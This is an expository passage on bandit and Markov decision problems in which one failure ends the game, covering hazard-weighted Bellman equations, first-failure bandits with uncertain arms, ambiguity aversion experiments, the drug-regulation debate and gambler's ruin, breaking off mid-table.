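# Bandit problems with an absorbing failure state: optimal policies when one bad outcome ends the game

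## Sequential choice when one failure is final

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose chances of reward may be unknown and can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and each option is called an arm. A gambler faces a row of machines, pulls one lever per round and must decide how long to test a machine before moving on. In the standard version, a gambler who makes a bad pull loses that round's reward and keeps playing.

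With an absorbing failure state, one kind of outcome ends the game permanently, and no further rewards follow. Examples include a machine breaking beyond repair, an animal starving, an insurer's reserve running out, and a fishery passing the point of collapse. Each round therefore puts all future rewards at risk as well as its own. The arm that maximizes the expected total reward may differ from the one that minimizes the chance of failure, and neither is necessarily the arm with the highest immediate reward.

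The problem is about as old as dynamic programming, the method used to solve it. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) described an owner of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, who has a single delicate machine. Each time the machine is used in a mine, it either digs out a fixed fraction of the gold remaining there and stays intact, or digs out nothing and breaks beyond repair. The yields and the odds differ between the mines, and the owner knows both. At each stage, the owner must choose which mine to work in order to get as much gold as possible before the machine breaks.

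### States, policies and values

The general model for such questions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and that action, not on how the state was reached. In the gold-mining problem, the state is the amount of gold left in each mine and the condition of the machine.

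A policy is a rule that specifies what to choose after every possible history. In principle, one could list all policies and compare their returns, but the list soon becomes too long. Bellman instead asked only what to do now, given the current state. This works because the rest of an optimal policy must itself be optimal from whatever state the first decision leads to, which Bellman called the principle of optimality.

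The value function maps each state to the expected future reward from that state under the best policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an absorbing state as one that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward. An absorbing failure state is a bad state of this kind, so its value is zero.

Some final states are welcome. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) works through the Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and ends the search by taking one prize. Even there, looking only one step ahead can lower the expected payoff. Suppose the searcher knows all the odds and already has a prize of 10. Box 1 costs 1 to open and holds 14 half the time. Box 2 also costs 1 and holds 18 one time in five. Each is otherwise empty. Looking one step ahead favours box 1, and a searcher who starts there and opens box 2 only if box 1 is empty expects 11.3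 after costs, compared with 11.4 for starting with box 2. The difference comes entirely from planning, since the searcher has nothing to learn about the odds.

### The Bellman equation with a hazard

The simplest model with a failure state has just one other state, in which the process is still running. Each arm pays a known reward r and ends the process with a known probability q, its hazard. The decision-maker collects r even if the round proves fatal. Write V_n for the value with n rounds to go, and set V_0 = 0. The principle of optimality then gives the Bellman equation:

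V_n = max over arms of [ r + (1 − q) V_(n−1) ]

The bracket contains the reward from this round plus the value of the remaining n − 1 rounds multiplied by the probability of surviving this round. Since V_(n−1) is the same for all arms, they can be compared by r − q V_(n−1). The second term is the expected loss from failure, which is the hazard q times the future value that a failure would destroy. For the same arm, this loss is larger when the remaining rounds are worth more.

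### Three arms

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 per round with hazard 0.01, arm B gives 3 with hazard 0.05, and arm C gives 0.1 with hazard 0.002. An arm with reward r and hazard q lasts 1/q rounds on average, including the fatal one, so playing only that arm until failure gives an expected total reward of r/q. This is 100 for A, 60 for B and 50 for C.

The greedy policy, which maximises immediate reward, plays B. The risk-minimising policy, which minimises the probability of failure regardless of reward, plays C. The reward-maximising policy over an unlimited horizon plays A. We can check that no mixture of arms does better by substituting a future value of 100 into the equation. A gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, B gives 98 and C gives 99.9. A gives the highest value, and it matches the 100 we substituted. Playing C for one round before returning to A would lower the expected total reward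 by only 0.1.

The best policy changes when the horizon (the number of rounds the process would run without a failure) is finite. In the last round, failure can't forfeit any later reward, so B is best, with its reward of 3. In earlier rounds, B yields 2 more than A but adds 0.04 to the hazard, so B is better as long as the expected reward from later rounds is below 2/0.04 = 50. Playing B through the last n rounds yields an expected 60 × (1 − 0.95^n), which is 49.5 for 34 rounds and 50.04 for 35. B is therefore still best with 35 rounds to go, since 34 rounds follow the current one, but A is best with 36 or more to go because the expected reward keeps rising towards 100. The best policy plays A until 35 rounds remain, then switches to B.

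Choosing C is never optimal, because C beats A only if the future is worth more than 0.9/0.008 = 112.5, and the future is never worth more than 100.

| Policy | Expected total, unlimited horizon | Expected total, 100 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 63.4 | 36.6% |
| Always B (greedy) | 60 | 59.6 | 0.6% |
| Always C (risk-minimising) | 50 | 9.1 | 81.9% |
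| A for 65 rounds, then B for 35 | – | 74.0 | 8.6% |

The policy that earns the most over 100 rounds fails more than nine times in ten. It still earns the most because it takes most of its risk near the end, when a failure destroys little. Judged by its survival rate, the policy would look reckless.

Why A first and B last, and not the other way round? Over two rounds, A then B earns 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, while B then A earns 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.95. The chance of surviving both rounds is the same in either order, so nothing that comes later can affect the comparison. In general the arm with the higher r/q should go first. Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, solved the gold-mining problem with exactly this swap. Their rule is to work the mine with the highest ratio of expected yield to probability of termination. As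 one mine empties its ratio falls, and the machine moves to the other. (Bellman's 1954 article prints a different denominator, one minus the fraction of gold mined, but the swap yields the termination probability.)

Bellman and Lehman also studied problems with a limited number of stages. When few stages remain, the best policy can differ from the ratio rule, but the difference disappears when enough remain, much as the stretch of B does above. They warned that the rule does not hold in general, and Bellman cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro for more complicated processes. The swap works only if playing one arm doesn't change the other's reward or risk of failure.

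Whether the fatal round yields a reward matters less. In the gold mines it yields none. Under that convention, playing each of the three arms for ever gives expected totals of 99, 57 and 49.9. Their ranking is unchanged, and the closing stretch of B shortens from 35 rounds to 33.

Reward and safety do not always conflict. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022) models a process that ends when a user abandons a service, and users become more likely to leave as their experience gets worse. The arm with the highest reward is therefore also the one most likely to keep the user, and a decision-maker who knows the odds should play it every time. The choice is harder when the arms rank differently by reward and by safety, as A, B and C do.

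### Discounting as survival

If every arm carried the same hazard q, the Bellman equation would be V_n = max over arms of [ r + γ V_(n−1) ], where γ = 1 − q. The same equation applies to a decision-maker who can never fail but discounts each later round by a further factor of γ, so a constant hazard is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state this equivalence for MDPs in general. For every policy, state and action, discounting by γ without risk gives the same value as not discounting and facing a probability 1 − γ of dying at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) makes the conversion explicit by adding a terminal state to the model, so that the discount on a reward at time t equals the probability that the process is still running at t.

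The discount factor γ can then be read as the probability of surviving each step, as well as a way to keep infinite sums finite. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process, sampled once an hour, with a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This implies a chance of ending of about two in a million per hour, so γ is roughly 0.999998. A discount factor of 0.99, which is common in computer experiments, would imply that the plant lasts about four days on average.

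If the hazard is constant but unknown, the survival curve can be averaged over the possible hazard rates. Sozou did this in 1998 for an exponential distribution of rates with mean k, and found that the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbola. With k = 0.01, half of all processes last 100 rounds, against 37% when the rate is known to be exactly 0.01, because the long-lived ones are mostly those with a low hazard. Fedus and colleagues built on this result and tested it in Pathworld, a toy problem in which the i-th path is i² steps long and pays i at its end. They could tune a single exponential discount to pick the right path, but it still put wrong values on the others. Survival is also evidence about the hazard, so it can change the best choice. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) contains a case in which the best policy switches arms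 after several rounds without a departure.

A hazard is no longer equivalent to a single discount factor once it depends on the action. Under a common factor γ, playing an arm forever earns r/(1 − γ), so B, with a reward of 3, beats A, with a reward of 1, however close γ is to 1. This happens because a common factor treats the length of the game as something the decision-maker cannot influence. Each arm needs its own factor, which is 0.99 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.998 for C.

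*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) makes the discount depend on the transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state together. Setting the discount to zero on the transition that ends the process removes the need for an absorbing state. Discounts that depend only on the state give wrong values in the paper's example, a short chain of states with a goal at one end. They would also fail for the three arms, because the arms share a single live state.

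Action-dependent hazards also mean that adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best. In an ordinary discounted problem that never ends, the ranking stays the same because every policy gains equally. With a failure state, only survivors collect the constant. If 0.2 is added to each reward in the example, playing for ever earns 120 with A, 64 with B and 150 with C, so the cautious arm, C, becomes the most profitable. (A and C tie when the constant is 0.125.) Zero on the reward scale must therefore represent what the decision-maker receives after failing.

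Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method that maximises reward subject to a minimum probability of survival, averaged over a random horizon. The standard approach adds this constraint to the objective with a weight, and they prove that the weight acts as a constant added to every reward. Raising the weight moves the solution from the reward-maximising policy towards the risk-minimising one. In their walking simulations, the reward is one minus the effort spent, so it already includes a constant that rewards the walker for continuing.

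### Surviving for ever

All three arms fail eventually. With a constant hazard of 1% per round, the chance of survival is 37% after 100 rounds and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000; C just takes longer to fail. Every policy in the example has zero probability of surviving forever, so "risk-minimising" can only mean a better chance of lasting to any given round. According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Shapley also assumed that play ends with probability 1 when he introduced stochastic games, the two-player relatives of MDPs.

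The chance of surviving forever is positive only if the hazard shrinks fast enough. Let q_t < 1 be the hazard in round t. The chance of surviving N rounds is (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_N). This product stays above some positive number as N grows if and only if the sum of the hazards is finite.

Since 1 − q is at most e^(−q), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some round add up to less than one half. The chance of failing at some point in those later rounds is at most the sum of their hazards, so the probability of surviving all of them is above one half. The finitely many earlier rounds multiply that probability by a positive number, so the product is positive.

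If the hazard in round t is 1/(t+1)², the hazards (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on) sum to about 0.645. The probability of surviving N rounds is (N+2)/(2(N+1)), which approaches one half as N grows. If the hazard is instead 1/(t+1), it still approaches zero, but the sum is infinite. The probability of surviving N rounds is then 1/(N+1), which approaches zero, so failure is eventually certain.

The online essay *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure* gives an example in which steady improvement still ends in certain failure. The success rate is 0.9 for ten rounds, 0.99 for the next hundred, 0.999 for the next thousand, and so on. The hazard falls tenfold from one block to the next, but each block is ten times longer, so the hazards in every block add up to 1 and only 35 to 37% of those who enter a block survive it. The essay shows that hazards falling geometrically, or like 1/t²,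 give a positive chance of surviving forever, and raises the question of whether slower improvement would be enough. It is enough as long as the hazards have a finite sum.

In practice, hazards often fall because a reserve grows. When a gambler has favourable odds and a growing bankroll, it takes an ever longer run of losses to go broke. The gambler may therefore have a real chance of never being ruined, even though every bet carries some risk.

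## A bandit that ends at the first failure

A hazard can fall even when there is no reserve to grow. If the odds are unknown, each success is evidence that the arm is good, so a player who has survived ten rounds can reasonably expect the eleventh to be safer than the first looked. Berry and Viscusi (1981), in *Bernoulli two-armed bandits with geometric termination*, studied this effect in about the simplest possible setting. There are two arms, each trial either succeeds or fails (hence "Bernoulli"), and the first failure ends the game.

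Arm X succeeds with an unknown probability p in every round, and arm Y with an unknown probability s. The player starts with a prior distribution over the possible values of p and s. The arms are independent if the player learns nothing about s by learning about p, and interdependent otherwise. Berry and Viscusi consider two payment schemes, a single prize for surviving all n rounds or a payment for each success.

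### Only successes to learn from

Over ten rounds of an ordinary bandit, a player can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories, and with two arms to choose from after each, there are 2^1023 policies. When the first failure ends play, the only history that ever calls for a decision is an unbroken run of successes. Ten such situations exist, so a policy is just a list of ten arms, and there are 1,024 possible lists. (A player whose reserve can absorb several losses is back with something closer to the larger problem.)

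The player still learns from each success. But the game continues only after a success, so the player can work out every update before the first round and has no reason to revise the list later.

With a single prize at the end, the order of the list doesn't matter either. Suppose the player uses arm X in a of the n rounds and arm Y in the rest. For given p and s, the chance of surviving is p^a s^(n−a), whatever the order. Averaging over the prior gives

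S(a) = E[ p^a s^(n−a) ].

That leaves eleven plans for ten rounds, one for each value of a from 0 to 10. Nine of them can be thrown out.

For any particular p and s, replacing one play of Y by one play of X multiplies the survival probability by p/s, so the logarithm of p^a s^(n−a) is a straight line in a. An average of such terms bends upwards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

S(a)² ≤ S(a−1) S(a+1),

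which is what it means for S to be log-convex. The ratio S(a+1)/S(a) therefore never falls as a increases. If swapping one Y for an X helps, then swapping the next one helps at least as much, and the player should keep going until no Y is left. If the first swap hurts, the player may have to compare the two ends, but no plan in the middle can beat both of them. The best plan is X in every round or Y in every round, whichever has the larger n-th moment, E[p^n] or E[s^n].

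This argument doesn't require the arms to be independent, and Berry and Viscusi's result for the terminal prize also covers interdependent arms. Suppose one of two machines succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the player has no idea which is which. A player who spreads the risk by playing each machine five times survives ten rounds with probability 0.45^5, or 1.8%, compared with 17.5% for one who picks a machine at random and sticks with it. Splitting the rounds guarantees five plays on the worse machine, and successes on the better one can't make up for a failure there because any failure ends the game.

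This behaviour is called stay-on-a-winner, a name taken from the ordinary bandit. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry proved that with two independent arms and a fixed number of rounds, an arm that was the right choice and succeeded is the right choice again. The rule doesn't cover choices after a failure, which account for most of the difficulty of ordinary bandits. When the game ends at the first failure, the player never faces those choices, so the rule determines every choice after the first.

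### What uncertainty is worth

Since the player commits to one arm, they only have to choose which one. For example, a known arm, K, might succeed with probability 0.8, while an uncertain arm, U, has a success probability of either 0.5 or 1, each equally likely. U's average success probability is 0.75, so K is better in a single round.

| Rounds to survive | K survives | U survives | Hazard of U in that round |
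|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 53.1% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 51.6% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 50.0% | 0.1% |

K is still slightly ahead at two rounds, behind at three, and far behind at ten. K's hazard stays at 20%, while the hazard the player faces with U drops quickly. U's success probability is fixed at either 0.5 or 1, but the bad version tends to fail early, so a player who is still in the game probably has the good one. The probability that U is perfect rises from one half at the start to two thirds after one success, four fifths after two and eight ninths after three.

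The gain comes from the variance of p. The chance of surviving two rounds on an arm is E[p²], which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For U that is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. A known arm has no variance, so at equal means the uncertain arm is always better over two rounds. For longer games, Jensen's inequality gives E[p^n] ≥ (E[p])^n. In the example, U starts with the lower mean and needs three rounds to make up the difference.

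Berry and Viscusi draw the consequence that more prior information makes an arm less attractive, because it reduces the prospect of long-term survival. The standard way to model prior information is a beta distribution, which treats the player's belief as if it came from M earlier trials, of which a share m succeeded. After k further successes, the hazard of the next round is

(1 − m) M / (M + k).

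A large M keeps the hazard close to 1 − m, because a few more successes hardly change an estimate already based on a lot of evidence. With m = 0.5 and M = 2, every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving ten rounds is then 1/11, or about 9%. With M = 200 it is 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for a coin known to be fair.

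A player with a beta prior is certain to fail eventually, because the hazards in the formula fall roughly like 1/k, which is too slow for their sum to be finite. U gives an even chance of never failing, but only because the prior puts probability one half on a perfect arm.

Information still helps the player. Suppose a free test before a three-round game reveals which version of U is on offer. The player can then take U if it is perfect and K if it isn't, and survives with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 75.6%, compared with 56.3% for playing U without the test. An uncertain arm is better than a known arm with the same mean, and resolving the uncertainty beforehand, when possible, is better still.

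### Payment for each success

When the only reward is a final prize, maximising expected reward also minimises the chance of failure. These aims can conflict when each success pays 1. Over three rounds, K earns an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952 and U earns 1.938, so the reward-maximising policy plays K although U is more likely to survive. K earns slightly more in the first two rounds, and U's advantage in the third is too small to make up the difference. With four or more rounds, U has both the higher expected reward and the higher chance of survival. With no limit on the number of rounds, K earns 4 on average, while U's expected total is infinite because there is an even chance that it never fails.

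A greedy policy plays K in every round because 0.8 is greater than 0.75, and K's successes give no information about U that could change the comparison.

Discounting makes K more attractive relative to U. Over an unlimited horizon, the two arms tie at a discount factor of γ = 0.5, and a more patient player, with a higher γ, should choose U. If γ is instead the probability that the game survives outside events after each round, U is better as long as the chance of such an event ending the game is below one half per round.

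For independent arms, Berry and Viscusi show that staying on a winner remains optimal when each success earns a reward. The two-round case shows why. If arms X and Y have success probabilities p and s, playing X and then Y earns E[p] + E[p]E[s] on average. If Y has the higher mean, playing Y twice earns more. If it doesn't, playing X twice earns at least as much, since E[p²] ≥ E[p]². Intuitively, a success on X raises the player's estimate of X and doesn't change the estimate of Y, so if Y looks better now, it also looked better before, and the player should have started with it.

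That reasoning no longer holds if a success on X also gives information about Y. Suppose a hidden state is good or bad with equal odds. Arm X succeeds with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.25 in the bad one. Arm Y always succeeds in the good state and always fails in the bad one. Over two rounds, playing X twice earns 1.011 on average and playing Y twice earns 1.000, but playing X and then Y earns 1.025. X is more likely to succeed in the first round, and its success raises the probability of the good state to 78%, which makes Y slightly more likely than X to succeed in the second. If the only prize is for surviving both rounds, it is again best to play a single arm, Y, in both rounds, which succeeds half the time.

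Berry and Fristedt (1983), in *Maximizing the length of a success run for many-armed bandits*, extend the result to any number of arms and let a success at stage i pay its own amount, α_i. When the arms are independent and the sequence of payments satisfies a condition they call superregularity, some optimal policy uses one arm forever. Without that condition, using one arm forever may not be optimal. Suppose the arms are K and U, the first success pays 3, the tenth pays 1 and the others pay nothing. The expected payment is 2.51 from using K throughout, 2.75 from using U throughout, and 2.80 from playing K once and U from then on. Starting with K improves the chance of the large first payment, and switching to U then improves the chance of the nine further successes needed for the last one.

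### The same arms when failure is not final

This mechanism differs from the familiar value of exploration. Suppose play continues after a failure and each success earns a reward of 1. Committing to U for n rounds then gives an expected total of 0.75n, compared with 0.8n for K. The variance of U does not affect its expected total, however long the game lasts.

In the ordinary bandit, uncertainty about an arm helps the player only if they can act on what the trials reveal. A single failure proves that U is the bad version, and the player can then move to K. Over two rounds, starting with U still earns slightly less than playing K (1.575 against 1.6), but over three rounds it earns more (2.44 against 2.40). Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, characterise the optimal policy for games with one known and one unknown arm. For a broad class of ways to weight the rounds,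 including equal weights over a fixed number of rounds and geometric discounting, a player who has once chosen the known arm should stay with it. The player should therefore try the uncertain arm first, if at all, and switch to the known one when the results disappoint.

In the first-failure game there is no retirement. The player gains from U without ever switching arms, because the payoff grows with survival time and long survival is possible only on a good arm.

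Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, set the two mechanisms side by side in a medical example. Treatment 1 works with a known probability of 0.5 in each of two periods. Treatment 2 works with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a bad result only means a period of illness, the patient should start with treatment 2, stay after a success and switch after a failure. That yields an expected 1.083 healthy periods, against 1 for treatment 1. (They print 1.085, from rounding.)

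In their second version, a bad result is death, and a patient who survives both periods is certain to live through a third. Treatment 2 then gives 1.17 expected periods of life, against 1 for treatment 1. This gain is twice as large as in the version with illness, although the patient never switches treatments. The gain nearly disappears if the belief about treatment 2 is based on the equivalent of 200 earlier trials, half of them successful, because one more success then raises the estimated success rate only from 1/2 to 101/201.

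### What people choose

In one-shot bets, people tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones, a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg described it in 1961 using two urns, one with a known mixture of balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn even when nothing suggests that the other is worse. This preference doesn't lower expected winnings in a single draw, but it can lower them substantially in a game that ends at the first failure.

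Viscusi and DeAngelis (2018), in *Decision irrationalities involving deadly risks*, tested people on two-armed games that ended at the first unsuccessful outcome. When the arms were independent, only a slim majority preferred the more ambiguous risk, which the theory recommends. When the choices were interdependent, participants were more averse to ambiguity than they should have been. Their decisions within a session were rational in several respects, but they did not improve their strategy over a series of rounds. Viscusi and DeAngelis relate this to the bounded rationality that people show in other difficult games.

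A game of this kind gives very little feedback, which makes the lack of improvement less surprising. In the three-round comparison of K and U, the survival rates are 51% and 56%, and a player would need about 800 games with each arm to clearly distinguish that difference from chance. A participant who plays a handful of games and dies early on the uncertain arm has learned almost nothing about whether choosing it was a mistake, but may well believe they have. Someone who understands the principle can choose correctly on the first attempt, but learning it from experience alone is slow.

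The difficulty also arises in games without a deadly outcome. In *Shunning uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) gave 99 students at Tilburg University a choice between two bags of poker chips. One bag held five red and five black chips. The other held ten chips that the student had drawn blindfolded from a box with equal numbers of each colour. Students won €10 for each correct guess of a chip's colour. Some students guessed once. Others guessed twice from the bag they chose, and could change their colour after seeing the first result. The first chip was returned to the bag before the second guess.

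With one guess the bags are equally good, and 23% chose the uncertain bag. With two guesses the uncertain bag is better, because the first chip is evidence of which colour is in the majority. A second guess that matches the first chip's colour wins 54.5% of the time, which raises the expected winnings from €10 to €10.45. Only 39% chose the uncertain bag. In a version with four chips per bag, the first draw reveals more and the uncertain bag is worth €11.20, yet only 29% chose it. The groups were small (33 and 35 students), so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that a larger benefit from learning attracted more people.

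The students' second guesses are more telling. Of the 23 who chose the uncertain bag in the two-guess games, nine then guessed against the evidence, either abandoning a colour that had just come up or sticking with one that had not. Any explanation of why the uncertain bag is better would presumably have to start with how the first draw should guide the second guess.

A third experiment is closer to the mathematics of the first-failure game. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) offered a bet that two balls drawn from an urn of unknown composition would match. The chance of a match is 0.5 if the urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and higher for any other mixture; with 60 red and 40 blue it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Because the probabilities are squared, variation raises the chance of winning, as it does for U over two rounds, but here the player doesn't need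 to learn or decide anything between draws.

Even so, 55% of a nationally representative US sample of 708 people preferred a bet with known odds, even though it had a lower chance of winning. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake, not because they fear a worse outcome, and report that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the preference. If they are right, teaching people the arithmetic of survival would change fewer choices than one might hope.

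### Should a drug regulator prefer uncertain risks?

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that public agencies make the same mistake. They argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is strongly averse to ambiguous risks. In their view, if two drugs have the same expected risk, the FDA should prefer the one whose risk is less well known, because doctors and regulators can learn about that drug and change course.

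Their central example is a drug whose rate of a certain side effect might be 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.178 and 0.722. The expected rate is 1%, so the first patients face the same risk as they would with a drug known to have a rate of exactly 1%. Once the true rate is known, the regulator withdraws the uncertain drug if the rate is 5% or 10%. The drug has a 90% chance of staying on the market, and its average rate is then 0.28%, so patients who use it from then on are much better off than they would be with the known drug.

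A drug company, by contrast, prefers the known 1% because it avoids the one-in-ten chance of a withdrawal and possible lawsuits. An official who fears blame also prefers it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recall asking FDA staff, in a training programme they ran about three decades earlier, why participants would not base decisions on uncertain risk estimates. The staff mainly answered that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

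Courts may reinforce the habit. In a survey of 91 state judges, Viscusi described an old contrast agent for medical scans with a well-established 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and a new one with a best estimate of 1 in 150,000. Some scientists thought the new agent's risk was zero, and others thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. When asked which agent they would market as head of the company, 57% chose the old one, mostly because they thought a known risk exposed the company to less liability. That may be a sound prediction about juries, but choosing the old agent means accepting more expected deaths.

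Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that if very few approved drugs are ever withdrawn, the agency is almost certainly too strict. The FDA approved 548 new chemical entities between 1975 and 1999, and 16 of them were withdrawn. That figure alone can't show whether the FDA was too strict, because the best withdrawal rate depends on how much harm a bad drug does before anyone notices.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser add the condition that early users must themselves benefit in expectation. Suppose drug 1 is known to be worth 70 on some scale of health, and drug 2 is equally likely to be worth 58 or 80. If one patient tries drug 2, a second can see the result and choose the better drug, and so expects 75. The first expects only 69. Compared with both taking drug 1, the two gain an average of 2 points each in expectation, but only because the first accepts an expected loss for the benefit of the second. (Viscusi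 and Zeckhauser's own calculation uses 68 instead of 69.) Medical ethics rules this out, and they don't propose to change that.

Researchers have since applied the argument to other hazards. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked US households what they would pay to remove suspected contaminants from drinking water. For the weed killer atrazine, people who believed it endangered them would pay $229 a year on average, those who weren't sure $168, and those who thought it posed no risk to them $83. For a chemical in plastic bottles, the averages were $205, $174 and $60. At the usual valuation of a statistical life, the average payments would make sense only if each contaminant killed around 5,000 Americans a year, far more than the evidence suggests. These surveys support the claim that uncertainty makes the public too cautious.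 Whether an uncertain risk is worth seeking out is a separate question, which depends on the argument about learning.

### The objection, and where the two sides differ

In *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, Randall rejects the conclusion. He compares games in which a player draws ten times from an urn of red and yellow balls and earns $10 for each yellow one. In the plain game, half the balls are yellow. In the ambiguous games, the urn comes from a set that averages half yellow, and some versions let the player leave the urn after two draws. The expected winnings are $50 in both the plain game and the ambiguous game without this option. They exceed $50 only if the player can leave a bad urn. Randall infers that an opportunity to learn is worthless without an opportunity to switch, and that nobody prefers ambiguity in itself, except perhaps people in desperate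 circumstances.

This is correct for his games, but they leave out the feature that produces Berry and Viscusi's result. Randall deliberately replaced the life-and-death stakes with small sums, and a red ball in his games costs $10 and nothing more. If the first red ball instead ended the game, the expected winnings would be $9.99 from the plain urn and $20.20 from an urn whose share of yellow balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even without switching. The gain depends on how much the urns vary. If each holds 50 balls and chance alone decides their colours, the shares stay close to one half and the expected winnings are only about $10.40.

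His case against looser regulation doesn't depend on the urns, though, and is harder to answer. Comparing two drugs "at the same expected risk" assumes that someone can state the expected risk of the uncertain one, but ambiguity often means that nobody can do so with confidence. And if the uncertainty concerns the drug itself, structured tests before release would resolve it more safely than leaving patients to find out. Similarly, in the three-round game, a free test that revealed which version of U was on offer raised survival from 56% to 76%.

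Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that waiting is worthwhile when an answer would arrive within a day or a month. But they reply that tests large enough to detect rare harms are often extremely expensive, and that watching patients after approval may be the only realistic way to find such harms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the price and speed of testing, which theorems about bandits can't settle.

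Randall also distinguishes uncertainty about a drug from differences between patients. If a treatment suits some people and not others, each patient benefits from having several approved treatments to try. But he says those differences occur naturally, and a regulator doesn't create value by approving riskier drugs. That is a fair point about switching, but the survival effect is the same whether the variation lies in the drug or in the patients. A treatment that is safe for half of all patients and kills each of the others with probability 0.5 per round leaves 56% alive after three rounds, even if the regulator knows these figures exactly.

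How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the judges' new contrast agent has a risk of 1 in 50,000 with probability one third and no risk otherwise. Over ten scans, a patient's chance of survival is about four in a billion higher than with a known risk of 1 in 150,000. The survival effect is therefore negligible for ordinary drugs, and the case for tolerating uncertainty must rest on the regulator's ability to withdraw a bad drug. A patient's death ends the patient's own sequence of decisions but not the regulator's, so the regulator faces an ordinary bandit.

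The numbers are quite different for grave illnesses and dangerous treatments. A patient who needs ten rounds of a treatment with a known survival rate of 90% per round has a 35% chance of surviving them all. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 80% or 100%, the chance is 55%. The two sides also give the most similar advice in these cases. Randall expects patients with very poor prospects to accept a policy of minimising harm from all sources, and he approves of regulators giving them easier access to experimental treatments.

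## A gambler with a target and a ruin level

A gambler with money in reserve can lose several bets and keep playing, whereas a gravely ill patient may not survive one failed treatment. The size of the reserve affects which risks are worth taking. In the oldest model of this kind, the gambler's ruin problem, a gambler starts with k units and bets one unit at a time at even money. The gambler wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Play stops when the gambler reaches a target of G units or has nothing left.

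For a gambler who must keep betting until one of these things happens, reaching the target and avoiding ruin are the same aim, as with the single prize in the first-failure game. (Someone free to walk away can avoid ruin altogether by never betting.)

### The gambler's ruin formula

Let P_k be the probability of reaching G before 0 from a fortune of k. The next bet leads to k + 1 or k − 1, so

P_k = p P_(k+1) + q P_(k−1), with P_0 = 0 and P_G = 1.

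Writing the left side as p P_k + q P_k and rearranging gives

P_(k+1) − P_k = c (P_k − P_(k−1)), where c = q/p.

Each extra unit therefore adds c times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. The first unit adds P_1, the second c P_1, the third c² P_1, and so on. All G units together must add up to 1, which fixes P_1 and gives

P_k = (1 − c^k) / (1 − c^G), or k/G if the game is fair.

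In a favourable game, where c is below 1, the first units of the reserve add the most to the gambler's chance of reaching the target. In an unfavourable game, the units closest to the target add the most.

As the target G grows without limit, the chance of reaching it before ruin approaches the chance of never going broke, which is 1 − c^k if p is above one half and zero otherwise. With 10 units and p = 0.6, the gambler has a 98.27% chance of never going broke and a 98.30% chance of reaching 20 units first, so nearly all the risk of ruin comes before the reserve doubles.

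Games with small bets can last a long time. In a fair game with one-unit bets, a gambler who starts with k units and has a target of G makes k(G − k) bets on average. A gambler with 1 unit and a target of 100 makes 99 bets on average, as Siegrist points out in *How to Gamble If You Must*, although half of such gamblers go broke on the first bet.

### Bold and timid play

Suppose the gambler has 10 units, wants to reach 20, and can choose the stake. Betting 2 units at a time is equivalent to starting with 5 units and betting 1 at a time to reach 10, so the formula also covers larger fixed stakes.

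| Stake per bet | Success at p = 0.4 | Success at p = 0.6 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.884 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1 | 10 |

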